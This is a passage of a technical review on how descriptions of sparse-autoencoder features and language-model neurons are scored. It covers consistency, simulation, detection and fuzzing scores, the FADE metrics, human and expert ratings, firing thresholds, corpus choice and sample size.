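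Related features activated in some of the missed cases. For example, one feature fired near the word "brain" in contexts where the brain sciences feature was often inactive. Anthropic concluded that one feature's sensitivity does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept. However, the team could not account for every clear instance of a concept with a combination of interpretable features. They presented this work as preliminary, and it covers only three features. Still, they originally picked those features for their straightforward interpretations, so there is little reason to expect a typical feature to do better.

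### Rare concepts make the scorer's mistakes costly

If one passage in a hundred fits a description, a scorer has to read about 10,000 random passages to find 100 that fit. Many concepts are far rarer than that, as the failed search for the Golden Gate Bridge shows.

Rarity also magnifies the scorer's errors. In the earlier example of 100,000 passages, 1,000 fit the description and 600 of those activate the feature. Suppose the scorer finds all 1,000 but also wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other 99,000. The test set then contains 990 passages that don't fit, and the feature is active on about three of them. The measured consistency is 603 / 1,990, or about 0.30, which is about half the true value of 0.60.

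A strict cutoff like Anthropic's protects against this error, but it also restricts the score to snippets that are largely about the concept, those rated 9 or 10. A passing mention of a monument in an article on another subject would be excluded.

### Simulation scores

Simulation is the oldest of the common automatic scores for language-model descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave a scorer the description and a passage and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations,

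simulation score = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / (n·σₐ·σₚ)

where aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, σₐ and σₚ are their standard deviations and n is the number of tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations.

A miss in the test passages lowers this score, because the scorer predicts activity on a token where the feature is inactive. But the usual "top-and-random" test set mixes the feature's strongest activating passages with random ones, and neither part is likely to contain many misses. In EleutherAI's example of a "stop" feature, a scorer could predict activity on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

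Most neurons score poorly even on this lenient test. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the OpenAI work, gives an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Directions that the researchers had optimised to be easy to explain averaged 0.718. A high score doesn't guarantee consistency. The neurons that Huang and colleagues tested all scored at least 0.8, but their average consistency was 0.64.

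### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection, in which the scorer makes one yes-or-no judgement per passage. They show it the description and five shuffled passages at a time and ask which ones have the described property. Each feature gets 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random passages on which it is inactive. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* defines the score as plain accuracy,

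detection score = (1/N) · Σ_c 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)]

where N is the number of test passages, y(c) is 1 if passage c activates the feature and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(c) is the scorer's judgement. When the two groups are the same size, this equals balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each group.

Fuzzing is a similar test at the level of tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Correct marks are on the tokens where the feature was active, and incorrect marks are on random tokens. EleutherAI placed the incorrect marks in activating passages in its 2024 version, while Neuronpedia places them in non-activating passages for the fuzzing score on its site.

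Paulo and colleagues report median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. The difference makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right token, while detection depends on recognising the right kind of passage.

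The two scores can differ widely for the same feature. One feature, whose description was about verbs that connect a subject to further information, often in a formal tone, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature activates on "is" in some sentences, such as "this is technically correct syntax", so a scorer that sees the word marked accepts it. In detection, the scorer also accepted a sentence ending "is better in the long run", where the feature was inactive even though its description applied. Detection found this inconsistency because linking verbs are common in random passages, but fuzzing could not, since a randomly marked token is rarely a linking verb.

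### How a high detection score can hide low consistency

When the concept is rare, detection has the same blind spot as fuzzing. The reason is that the test set contains far too many activating passages. Let

- s be the share of activating passages that fit the description (activation specificity),
- m be the share of non-activating passages that fit it, and
- p be the share of all passages in the corpus that activate the feature.

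On a test set that is half activating and half random non-activating passages, a scorer that judges fit perfectly gets

balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − m) / 2

precision on the test set = s / (s + m)

Precision here means the share of the passages fitting the description that activate the feature. It would be the consistency if the test set had the same composition as the corpus. In the corpus itself,

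consistency = s·p / (s·p + m·(1 − p))

In the example, s is 600 / 900, or 67 percent, m is 400 / 99,100, or 0.4 percent, and p is 0.9 percent. Balanced accuracy is 0.83 and precision on the test set is 0.99, while the true consistency is 0.60. The gap comes from the factor (1 − p) / p, which is about 110. Each non-activating passage in the test set represents about 110 times as many passages in the corpus as each activating one, but both scores weight them equally.

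The next table gives the scores for the three earlier cases, which differ only in the number of misses. The last two columns give the correlation between fitting the description and activating the feature, with each treated as yes or no.

| Misses in the corpus | Consistency | Balanced accuracy | Precision on the test set | Correlation on the test set | Correlation on the whole corpus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
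| 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 9,400 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Consistency falls from 1.00 to 0.06 while balanced accuracy drops by less than 0.05. All three descriptions would pass the detection cutoff of 0.7 that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses to exclude low-quality descriptions. Correlation does much better on the whole corpus than on the test set, so the problem with simulation scores comes more from the choice of passages than from the formula.

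Oikarinen and colleagues found the same thing in a test of 18 evaluation metrics. They took neurons with known concepts in image and language models, and added each concept's label to enough random inputs to make the concept look twice as common. For a neuron that matched its concept perfectly, this cuts consistency from 1 to 0.5 and leaves activation specificity at 1. A useful metric should give the altered labels a lower score. Ordinary correlation fell noticeably for 99.9 percent of neurons, and the F1 score for 99.8 percent. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 percent, and correlation on top-and-random samples for 60 percent. In simulations, most of the failing metrics worked well when a neuron was active on more than 10 percent of inputs, but stopped working as activations became rarer. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active on less than 0.1 percent of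 their data.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) show the practical downside in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, which used descriptions at natural frequencies. They trained a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, with 32,768 features, exactly 32 of them active on each token. They then replaced the real activations with a language model's predictions from the descriptions and measured how well the altered model could still predict text.

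If the predictions were right for 99 percent of inactive features, which would look excellent in a detection test, the language model would still wrongly predict activity in about 320 features per token, ten times the number that are active. At most about one in ten of its predicted activations would be correct. The predictions were actually right for about 80 percent of inactive features, which means about 6,500 false predictions per token. Part of the error must come from the predictor, the fairly small Llama 3 8B, rather than the descriptions.

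Paulo and Belrose then rescaled each feature's predictions so that they were high only as often as the feature's actual activations were. This removed many false predictions but also many correct ones. When all the features were replaced, the model did about as well as when the layer's output was set to zero. Descriptions with higher detection scores gave more accurate predictions, so detection scores are useful for ranking descriptions, but they don't show how often a description will be right when it predicts activity.

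### The four FADE metrics

Of the four measures in *FADE*, clarity uses written passages, responsiveness and purity use corpus text, and faithfulness concerns the model's output.

**Clarity.** This compares the feature's activation on passages written from the description with its activation on ordinary text:

clarity = | 2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1 |

Here a_c is the activation on a random written passage and a_n is the activation on a random passage from the corpus. A value of 0 means that written passages rank no higher than corpus passages, and 1 means that they always rank higher.

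An SAE feature is exactly zero on most text, so ties are frequent. Suppose a feature activates on 60 percent of the written passages and 1 percent of ordinary ones, with similar strength in both. If a tie counts as half a win, as is usual for such rankings, clarity is 0.59, almost the same as consistency on written text. The published formula counts ties as zero, which would reduce clarity to 0.19.

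**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to corpus passages. The scorer rates 500 passages as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly expressed) or 2 (clearly present), and the researchers discard the 1s. Fifty passages come from the feature's strongest activations. The other 450 come in equal numbers from four bands of the activation ranking: the bottom half, the next quarter, the next fifth and the top 5 percent.

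The sampling used for responsiveness leaves out most of the misses, so it can make a feature look more consistent than it is. With the numbers from the 100,000-passage example, about 70 of the 500 sampled passages would activate the feature, and about 47 of those would fit the description. Only one or two of the roughly 430 inactive passages would fit. The feature would therefore be active on about 96 percent of the fitting passages in the sample, compared with 60 percent in the corpus.

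**Purity.** This uses the same rated passages to test whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average precision,

purity = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

At each possible firing threshold j, the sample's activation specificity, pⱼ, is the share of passages above the threshold that contain the concept, and its consistency, rⱼ, is the share of concept passages that lie above the threshold. Misses can reduce purity, but the sample contains so few that purity mostly reflects unrelated text that activates the feature.

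**Faithfulness.** The last metric asks whether changing the feature changes what the model writes. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50, let the model continue 50 passages for 30 tokens each, and record the share of continuations that express the concept:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R_max is the highest share for any factor, and R₀ is the share when the feature is set to zero. If the concept appears in 2 percent of continuations with the feature at zero and in 20 percent at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.18. This metric does not measure consistency, because a feature can steer the model towards a concept and still be inactive on most text about it.

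The main results for SAEs come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compare Neuronpedia's descriptions with ones that the *FADE* team generated.

| Descriptions | SAE features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FADE team | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| FADE team | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
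| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Clarity is well below responsiveness in every row, and it falls furthest in the larger SAE. The team suggests that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate description that would activate a feature in a small SAE does not activate one in a large SAE.

The team also found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. One is described as the frequent presence of the token "self" in object-oriented programming. Its responsiveness is 0.93 and its purity is 0.81, but it does not activate on every "self", and text written from the description does not reliably activate it. Another feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". This combination of scores suggests that a description is close to the right concept but too broad.

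The team also compared these metrics with simulation scores, using published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The top 10 percent by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. One neuron had a simulation score of 0.77 for a description about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". It did activate on such names, but also on the word "is" and on some code, and its purity was close to zero. A description can therefore get a high simulation score even if the neuron also activates on unrelated text or fails to activate on text that fits the description.

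### Correcting the sample

The formula for consistency can correct the distortion caused by the mix of passages, but it needs values for p and m. p is easy to measure by running the model over the corpus, but m is hard to estimate. In the example, only 0.4 percent of non-activating passages fit the description, so a random set of 100 will contain none about two thirds of the time, which gives a corrected consistency of 1.00. If the set contains one, the estimate is 0.38, and if it contains two, the estimate is 0.23. None of these is close to the true value of 0.60. A stable estimate would take thousands of random passages per feature with this method.

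Sampling passages that fit the description is more efficient. A random sample of 100 such passages from the corpus would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05. A method that takes little compute, such as comparing text embeddings, can find candidates for the scorer to check. But if the researcher tests only the best candidates, the score will measure consistency only on the most obvious examples of the concept.

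Importance sampling avoids this bias by giving every passage some chance of selection and then correcting for the unequal chances. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Top Activations*, used it to evaluate descriptions of neurons in image models. Having people label a whole dataset for one neuron and one description would have cost about $600, so they used SigLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, to estimate which images contained the concept. They then favoured images whose estimate and neuron activation together mattered most to the correlation. This required about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a similar error.

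They were estimating correlation, but the same correction works for consistency. If qᵢ is the chance of selecting passage i, the estimate is

consistency ≈ Σᵢ (fitᵢ · activeᵢ / qᵢ) / Σᵢ (fitᵢ / qᵢ)

where fitᵢ and activeᵢ are each 1 or 0. For this purpose, it would be better to select passages by the estimated presence of the concept alone, because favouring high activations leaves out the misses. The cheap estimate still has to be reasonably good. A fitting passage that it rated as very unlikely will have a tiny qᵢ and a huge weight, and one such passage can swing the whole result.

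### Adding near misses

A different approach is to make the non-activating half of a detection test harder by including passages that resemble the activating ones. If a description is too broad, the scorer will accept these passages and the detection score will fall. For the feature that activates on "don't stop", passages containing "bus stop" or "full stop" would be good tests.

One way to find near misses is through similar features. EleutherAI looked for features whose SAE directions were close to that of the feature under test and used their activating passages as counterexamples. It left the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that are often active together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with this by using only counterexamples on which the feature under test is inactive. For each feature, it tests up to 50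 such passages and 50 random passages on which the feature is inactive, and reports the two sets of scores separately.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a score based entirely on such comparisons. For each feature, the method finds the features that activate on the most similar sets of passages, then pairs the feature's own passages with theirs. A language model rates both passages in a pair against the feature's description, and the score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own passage is rated higher. The paper gives "plural nouns", a description shared by 101 features, as an example that would score badly. If each of those features responds to a different set of plural nouns, the description may fit every passage that activates any of them, even though none of them activates on most plural nouns.

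Near misses show that a description is too broad, but not how often it will fail in ordinary text. Testing only the most confusing passages overstates the problem, while testing random ones understates it. This method also finds only the misses that activate a neighbouring feature. Anthropic's search wasn't restricted in this way, and it found clear instances of a concept that the team couldn't account for with any combination of interpretable features.

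## Human ratings and human-written descriptions

Most of the scores described so far rely on a language model to judge what a description covers. People can make the same judgement, and researchers usually treat human ratings as the standard for checking automatic ones. But in many human studies, raters see only examples on which the feature is active, so these studies can't detect cases where the feature should activate but doesn't. People can also write the descriptions. In a 2026 comparison, descriptions by experts scored lower than automatic ones, probably in part because of how they were scored.

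### The 2023 rubric

Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgement when they compared SAE features with neurons. Their annotator formed an interpretation of each feature from its activating examples and its output effects, meaning the tokens it makes the model more likely to predict next. The annotator then gave points for five items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---:|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
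| How consistent the high-activation tokens are with the interpretation | 0–5 |
| How consistent the output effects are with the interpretation | 0–3 |
| A clear gap in size between consistent and inconsistent output effects | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

These add up to 15, but the maximum is 14. The point for a gap in size is available only if some output effects are inconsistent, and in that case the item above it can't get its full 3 points.

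Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept if one looks only at their strongest activations. The team therefore divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. A blinded annotator, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, each separately against the overall interpretation.

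The median score was 12 for intervals from SAE features and 0 for neurons. A 0 meant the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

Weaker activations fitted the interpretations less well than stronger ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would cause inconsistent behaviour mainly at low activations. The total score partly hides this poorer fit because up to 9 points come from confidence, output effects and specificity, which mostly concern the interpretation as a whole. In principle, an interval in which no token fitted the interpretation could still score above 8. A score of 12 is more informative, since it requires at least 3 of the 5 points for the tokens.

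Although the rubric uses the word "consistent", it measures something closer to activation specificity. The annotator judges only tokens on which the feature is active, so the score doesn't depend on how many passages fit the description but fail to activate the feature.

To find misses, the team had to start from the concept, as they did with the Arabic feature. They repeated that check on a DNA feature, using a program that recognises strings of A, C, G and T. The feature's activity and the program's output had a correlation of 0.8, and most of the disagreements the team examined were DNA that the program had failed to recognise, such as triplets separated by a space. In one case the program correctly recognised DNA where the feature was inactive, but the feature became active on the next token. As with the split Arabic characters, this is a miss only if one counts by token.

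A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its program. The team attributed this mostly to the program, which accepted hexadecimal strings as well. But the feature also stayed inactive on single digits within base64 text, where a different feature fired. The rubric would not deduct points for these missed digits.

### Newer evidence on neurons

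The median of 0 for neurons comes from one annotator and a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), who ran large online studies, note that direct human comparisons of neurons with SAE-style features are still limited.

Recent work on larger models is more favourable to neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemanticity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

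Shone and Dunlap's result concerns what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as when it fires. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. "Adds the name John" may describe the neuron's effect well, but it doesn't specify which passages activate the neuron, so nobody could measure the description's consistency without a further claim about inputs.

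### Asking raters about the concept instead of the activations

Studies with paid online raters usually show them the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask how well a description matches. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues object that this ignores whether all inputs matching the description activate the neuron (*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, 2025, a version of the importance-sampling study discussed earlier). They instead showed raters a description and 15 images, asked them to select the images that contained the concept, and compared the selections with the neuron's activations. An image that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron therefore counts against the description.

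But raters make mistakes. The team measured an error rate of about 13 percent, even though they had chosen neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". As with automatic scorers, these errors distort the score most when the concept is rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 passages, a single rater with this error rate would lower the measured consistency from 0.60 to 0.04.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduce this problem by combining several ratings with Bayes' rule. If k of m raters accept an input, the probability that it really contains the concept is

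P(fits | ratings) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

where η is the error rate and π is the probability before any ratings. With η = 0.13 and π = 0.01, one acceptance from a single rater raises the probability to only 6 percent. Two out of two raise it to 31 percent, and three out of three to 75 percent. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when the description itself is ambiguous.

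Results improved when the team replaced the fixed π with SigLIP's estimate for each image. This change and importance sampling let them use two raters and 90 images per neuron, which cost $0.72 per description. They expected the resulting correlations to be off by about 12 percent.

They used this method to compare five ways of describing neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two image models. The best method picks one concept from a fixed list to match the neuron's whole range of activations. Its descriptions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the activations, compared with 0.12 for each of the two methods based on large language models. The researchers think the language models did worse partly because they saw only the strongest activations and wrote overly specific descriptions. They also warn that non-expert raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist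 knowledge.

### How closely people and language models agree

A human rating of a description depends on both the feature and the description's wording. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, remove the effect of wording with intruder detection, a task that uses no description. An evaluator sees five short passages, four that activate the feature and one intruder that activates a different feature instead, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

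Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time when the activating passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. Their accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 largely agreed with them about which features were easy, with a correlation of 0.83 between its accuracy and theirs across features. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude had correlations of 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other. These three correlations are rough because each feature had only three to five trials. Stronger models generally agreed well with people, but the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.52.

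This is good evidence that a capable language model can stand in for a person when ranking features by how recognisable their activating passages are. It's weaker evidence about absolute scores, since people mostly found the features more interpretable than Claude did. The raters also wrote the paper and know how SAE features tend to behave.

Intruder detection doesn't measure consistency either. An intruder chosen from other features' examples will rarely be a miss, meaning a passage that should activate the feature but doesn't. A miss would be hard to pick out as the intruder because it would look just like the activating passages.

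Among the automatic scores that do use descriptions, fuzzing correlated more strongly with human accuracy (0.77) than detection did (0.48). A low detection score by itself is therefore fairly weak evidence that a person would find the feature hard to recognise.

### Descriptions written by experts

Descriptions by researchers can have low consistency too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in the model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. Attention heads move information between tokens. On 150 examples of ordinary text, this head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label came from a study of one narrow task, where the head may behave more regularly, but someone who read only the label would expect the head to behave that way on most text.

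Parkhamchuk and Payne directly compared human and automatic descriptions. They first reviewed 50 descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing features from activating examples, and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven were for features better described by their effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. For example, Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u".

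They then built an agent that could form a hypothesis, test it on new sentences and revise it. They also had experts in mechanistic interpretability write descriptions using the tools on Neuronpedia, where the experts could try prompts and artificially increase a feature's activation. All three methods described the same 27 features from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the automatic scoring.

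| Source of the descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human experts | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Agent | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Delphi | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The experts wrote the best description for only one feature. Another team found a smaller difference in the same direction for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with automatic descriptions averaging 0.61 and hand-written ones 0.55.

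But in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, the experts were nearly level on the embedding score, which uses a text-embedding model to test whether a description is closer in meaning to activating passages than to others. The experts' descriptions were apparently about the right subjects, and the large gap appeared only when a language model applied them as rules.

Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and got a detection score of 0.98. The expert's description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 0.59. Any passage containing "so far" fits both descriptions, and random passages seldom contain the other two phrases. A careful reader would therefore give the descriptions similar scores, so most of the difference probably comes from the scorer's mistakes.

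Other low scores have different causes. The expert described one feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. This description scored 0.55 on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 0.86. Detection is a poor test of claims about what comes next. Another expert description, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate in manual tests, but this case is harder to judge without figures for those tests.

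They argue that experts lose points for being thorough. More than 98 percent of a feature's activations are outside the strongest group, and these weaker activations are much noisier. A description that accounts for them needs qualifications, which can confuse the scorer. Qualifications that correctly exclude near misses also add little to the detection score, because detection rarely includes near misses.

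But noisy activations can't be the whole explanation. If they were, the experts should come closer to Delphi on features that mostly respond to one token. For the five features where a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, the experts averaged 0.70 and Delphi 0.90. For the five most diffuse features, the averages were 0.60 and 0.76. The groups are small, but the gap was no smaller for the simple features. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that flaws in the SAE features limit everyone's scores, but this result counts against that as an explanation of why the experts did worse than the machines.

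The scoring seems to favour short, literal descriptions that are easy to apply, the style that Delphi and the agent tend to produce. As the researchers refined the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. In one run, the agent tried 45 rewordings of a description and gained 2 percentage points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi.

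It's less clear that the scorer favours machine-written text in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic descriptions and scored both sets, so it may just be better at applying descriptions in its own phrasing. One test would be to rewrite the experts' descriptions in Delphi's style without changing their meaning. If their scores then rose to Delphi's level, style would explain the gap. Another test would be to have people apply both sets of descriptions to the same passages.

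None of the three scores measures how often a feature activates on passages that fit its description, so the experts' descriptions could still have higher consistency than Delphi's. Generation scoring would be a more direct test, and experts would also score higher for correctly excluding cases where the feature stays inactive.

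## How thresholds, samples and judges change the score

Even in a direct test of consistency, a feature's score depends on how the test is set up. Two teams can test the same description on the same ten passages and get 0.8 and 0.2 because they define activation differently. The length of the passages, the corpus, the number of examples and the judge's mistakes also change the score.

### The firing threshold

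Let a(s) be the feature's highest activation in passage s. Consistency at threshold τ is then

c(τ) = P(a(s) > τ | s fits the description)

Raising the threshold τ can lower the score but never raise it. Suppose a feature's highest recorded activation is 80, and its activations a(s) on ten fitting passages are 0, 0, 4, 9, 15, 22, 31, 38, 47 and 62. The score is 0.8 if any activation counts, 0.7 if the threshold is a tenth of the maximum, and 0.2 if it is half the maximum. The 0.8 measures how often the feature responds at all, while the 0.2 measures how often it responds strongly relative to its best examples.

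A threshold defined as a fraction of the maximum can also rise when researchers search more text, because they may find a higher activation. The Dart feature discussed earlier had a recorded maximum of 80.6 until a written sentence reached 135.5. Adding that sentence to the record would raise the half-maximum threshold from 40.3 to 67.8. Every description of the feature could then get a lower score, even though the feature hadn't changed.

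Fixed activation thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) counted a feature of the small model Pythia-160M as active only above an activation of 0.1. For Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, they set the threshold at 100 because its SAE activations run into the hundreds and thousands.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivity score makes little use of activation strength, so a text that barely activates a feature counts as much as one that activates it strongly. Reporting c(τ) at several thresholds would fix this with almost no extra work, since the researcher has already recorded the activations.

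### Thresholds for neurons

Zero is a natural threshold for an SAE feature because its activation is exactly zero on most tokens. Neurons in current language models have nonzero activations on nearly every token, so counting any nonzero activation would make almost every description look perfectly consistent.

The neuron study by Tigges and colleagues supports setting a high threshold. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each forward pass in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Strongly negative activations matter too, so a description of a neuron should specify the sign. Tigges and colleagues could also describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues found much the same for SAE features using activation intervals.

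Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write the neuron descriptions by running experiments, and then tested the descriptions in three ways. In the detection test, a language model used the descriptions to tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. As with other detection scores, the same accuracy can go with very different levels of consistency. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 3 percent of passages, and the test set is half firing passages and half random ones. If the judge is wrong about 5 percent of each half, the neuron would fire on only 37 percent of the passages the judge picks out of ordinary text. If the judge misses 9 percent of the firing passages but wrongly accepts only 1 percent of the others, its accuracy is still 95 percent, but the neuron would fire on 74 percent of the passages it picks.

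The simulation test was more demanding. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. The researchers put back activations that a language model had predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this undid. It undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. The predicted activations covered the high-activation range, where the neuron matters most. Like other simulation tests, though, this one probably included few misses.

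Researchers also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons strongly respond to. But it doesn't measure how often a neuron fires when its description says it should, because one record-breaking text is enough to succeed, however many others fail.

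### One token or a whole passage

Most studies count a passage as a success if the feature is active on any of its tokens. This is sensible for a description such as "legal disputes", which doesn't specify which token should activate the feature. But it is lenient, because a passage that mentions watermelon five times counts as a full success even if the feature activates on only one mention. Scoring each mention separately would give 0.2.

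Longer passages also offer more chances for an unrelated activation. If a feature is active on a share r of tokens, scattered at random, the chance that a passage of n tokens activates it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly used SAEs that allow an average of 160 active features per token. Dividing 160 by the total number of features gives the average feature's activation rate.

| SAE | Features | Average share of tokens | 32-token passage | 128-token passage |
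|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus-8B | 65,536 | 0.24% | 8% | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 0.98% | 27% | 72% |

Real activations cluster in related text, so the true rates for unrelated passages should be lower, though individual features vary a lot. Still, for a feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens, a score of 0.72 on 128-token passages could be no higher than the rate for unrelated passages. The score needs a baseline from passages of the same length that don't fit the description, measured as the share of them that activate the feature.

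### Passage length and lost context

Shorter passages reduce these accidental activations but can remove context the feature needs, so Tian and colleagues excluded features that often failed on their own shortened examples. Across 112 SAEs from SAEBench, average sensitivity was 0.830 before this exclusion and 0.983 after it. The excluded features, about 36 percent of the total, must have averaged roughly 0.55.

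The exclusion also removed most of the differences between SAE designs. For the 65,000-feature SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity ranged from 0.776 for the Matryoshka design to 0.893 for the best design. After the exclusion, all seven designs were between 0.978 and 0.986. Without this rule, a comparison of the designs would mostly have measured how reliably their features activate on short passages.

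A feature may fail on a shortened example because it needs the missing context, or because it is so close to its threshold that any small change turns it off. The exclusion removes both kinds of feature, but the second kind really is unreliable, so 0.983 should not be treated as the true value, or the excluded failures as mere artefacts. For existing text, running each test passage inside a longer text, as Anthropic did in its corpus search, avoids having to choose whether to exclude these features. For written examples, the writer would have to produce longer passages.

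### The corpus

Researchers can only score a feature on text that contains what it responds to. Van der Ben and colleagues took 10,000 passages from each of four sources: the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, and GitHub code. In one set of Pythia-160M features, 258 activated at least once on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia, but only 190 activated on all four sources. Average scores from two corpora can therefore differ because the averages cover different features.

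The corpus also affects what the explainer writes. For one Pythia feature, the description from Wikipedia was "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions", while the one from GitHub was about computer viruses. Both may be accurate for their own source. A description that covers both meanings has a consistency that depends on how common each one is,

c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of fitting passages with each meaning, and c₁ and c₂ are the feature's consistency on them. If the feature activates on 90 percent of the medical passages and 30 percent of the computing ones, its consistency is 0.87 where 95 percent of the fitting passages are medical. It is 0.33 where only 5 percent are.

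Shone and Dunlap say that researchers moved away from neurons partly because neuron descriptions tend to change with the dataset. The choice of dataset also depends on what the description is for. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Tigges and colleagues, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one original motive for interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A high score on ordinary web text is weak evidence that a description will hold in those situations.

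### How many examples

Many published scores use ten test passages per feature. If eight of the ten activate the feature, the score is 0.8, but its margin of error is large. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of passages and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The more familiar formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. It would give an upper limit of 1.05 for eight out of ten, and no margin of error at all for ten out of ten.

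| Activations | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.49–0.94 |
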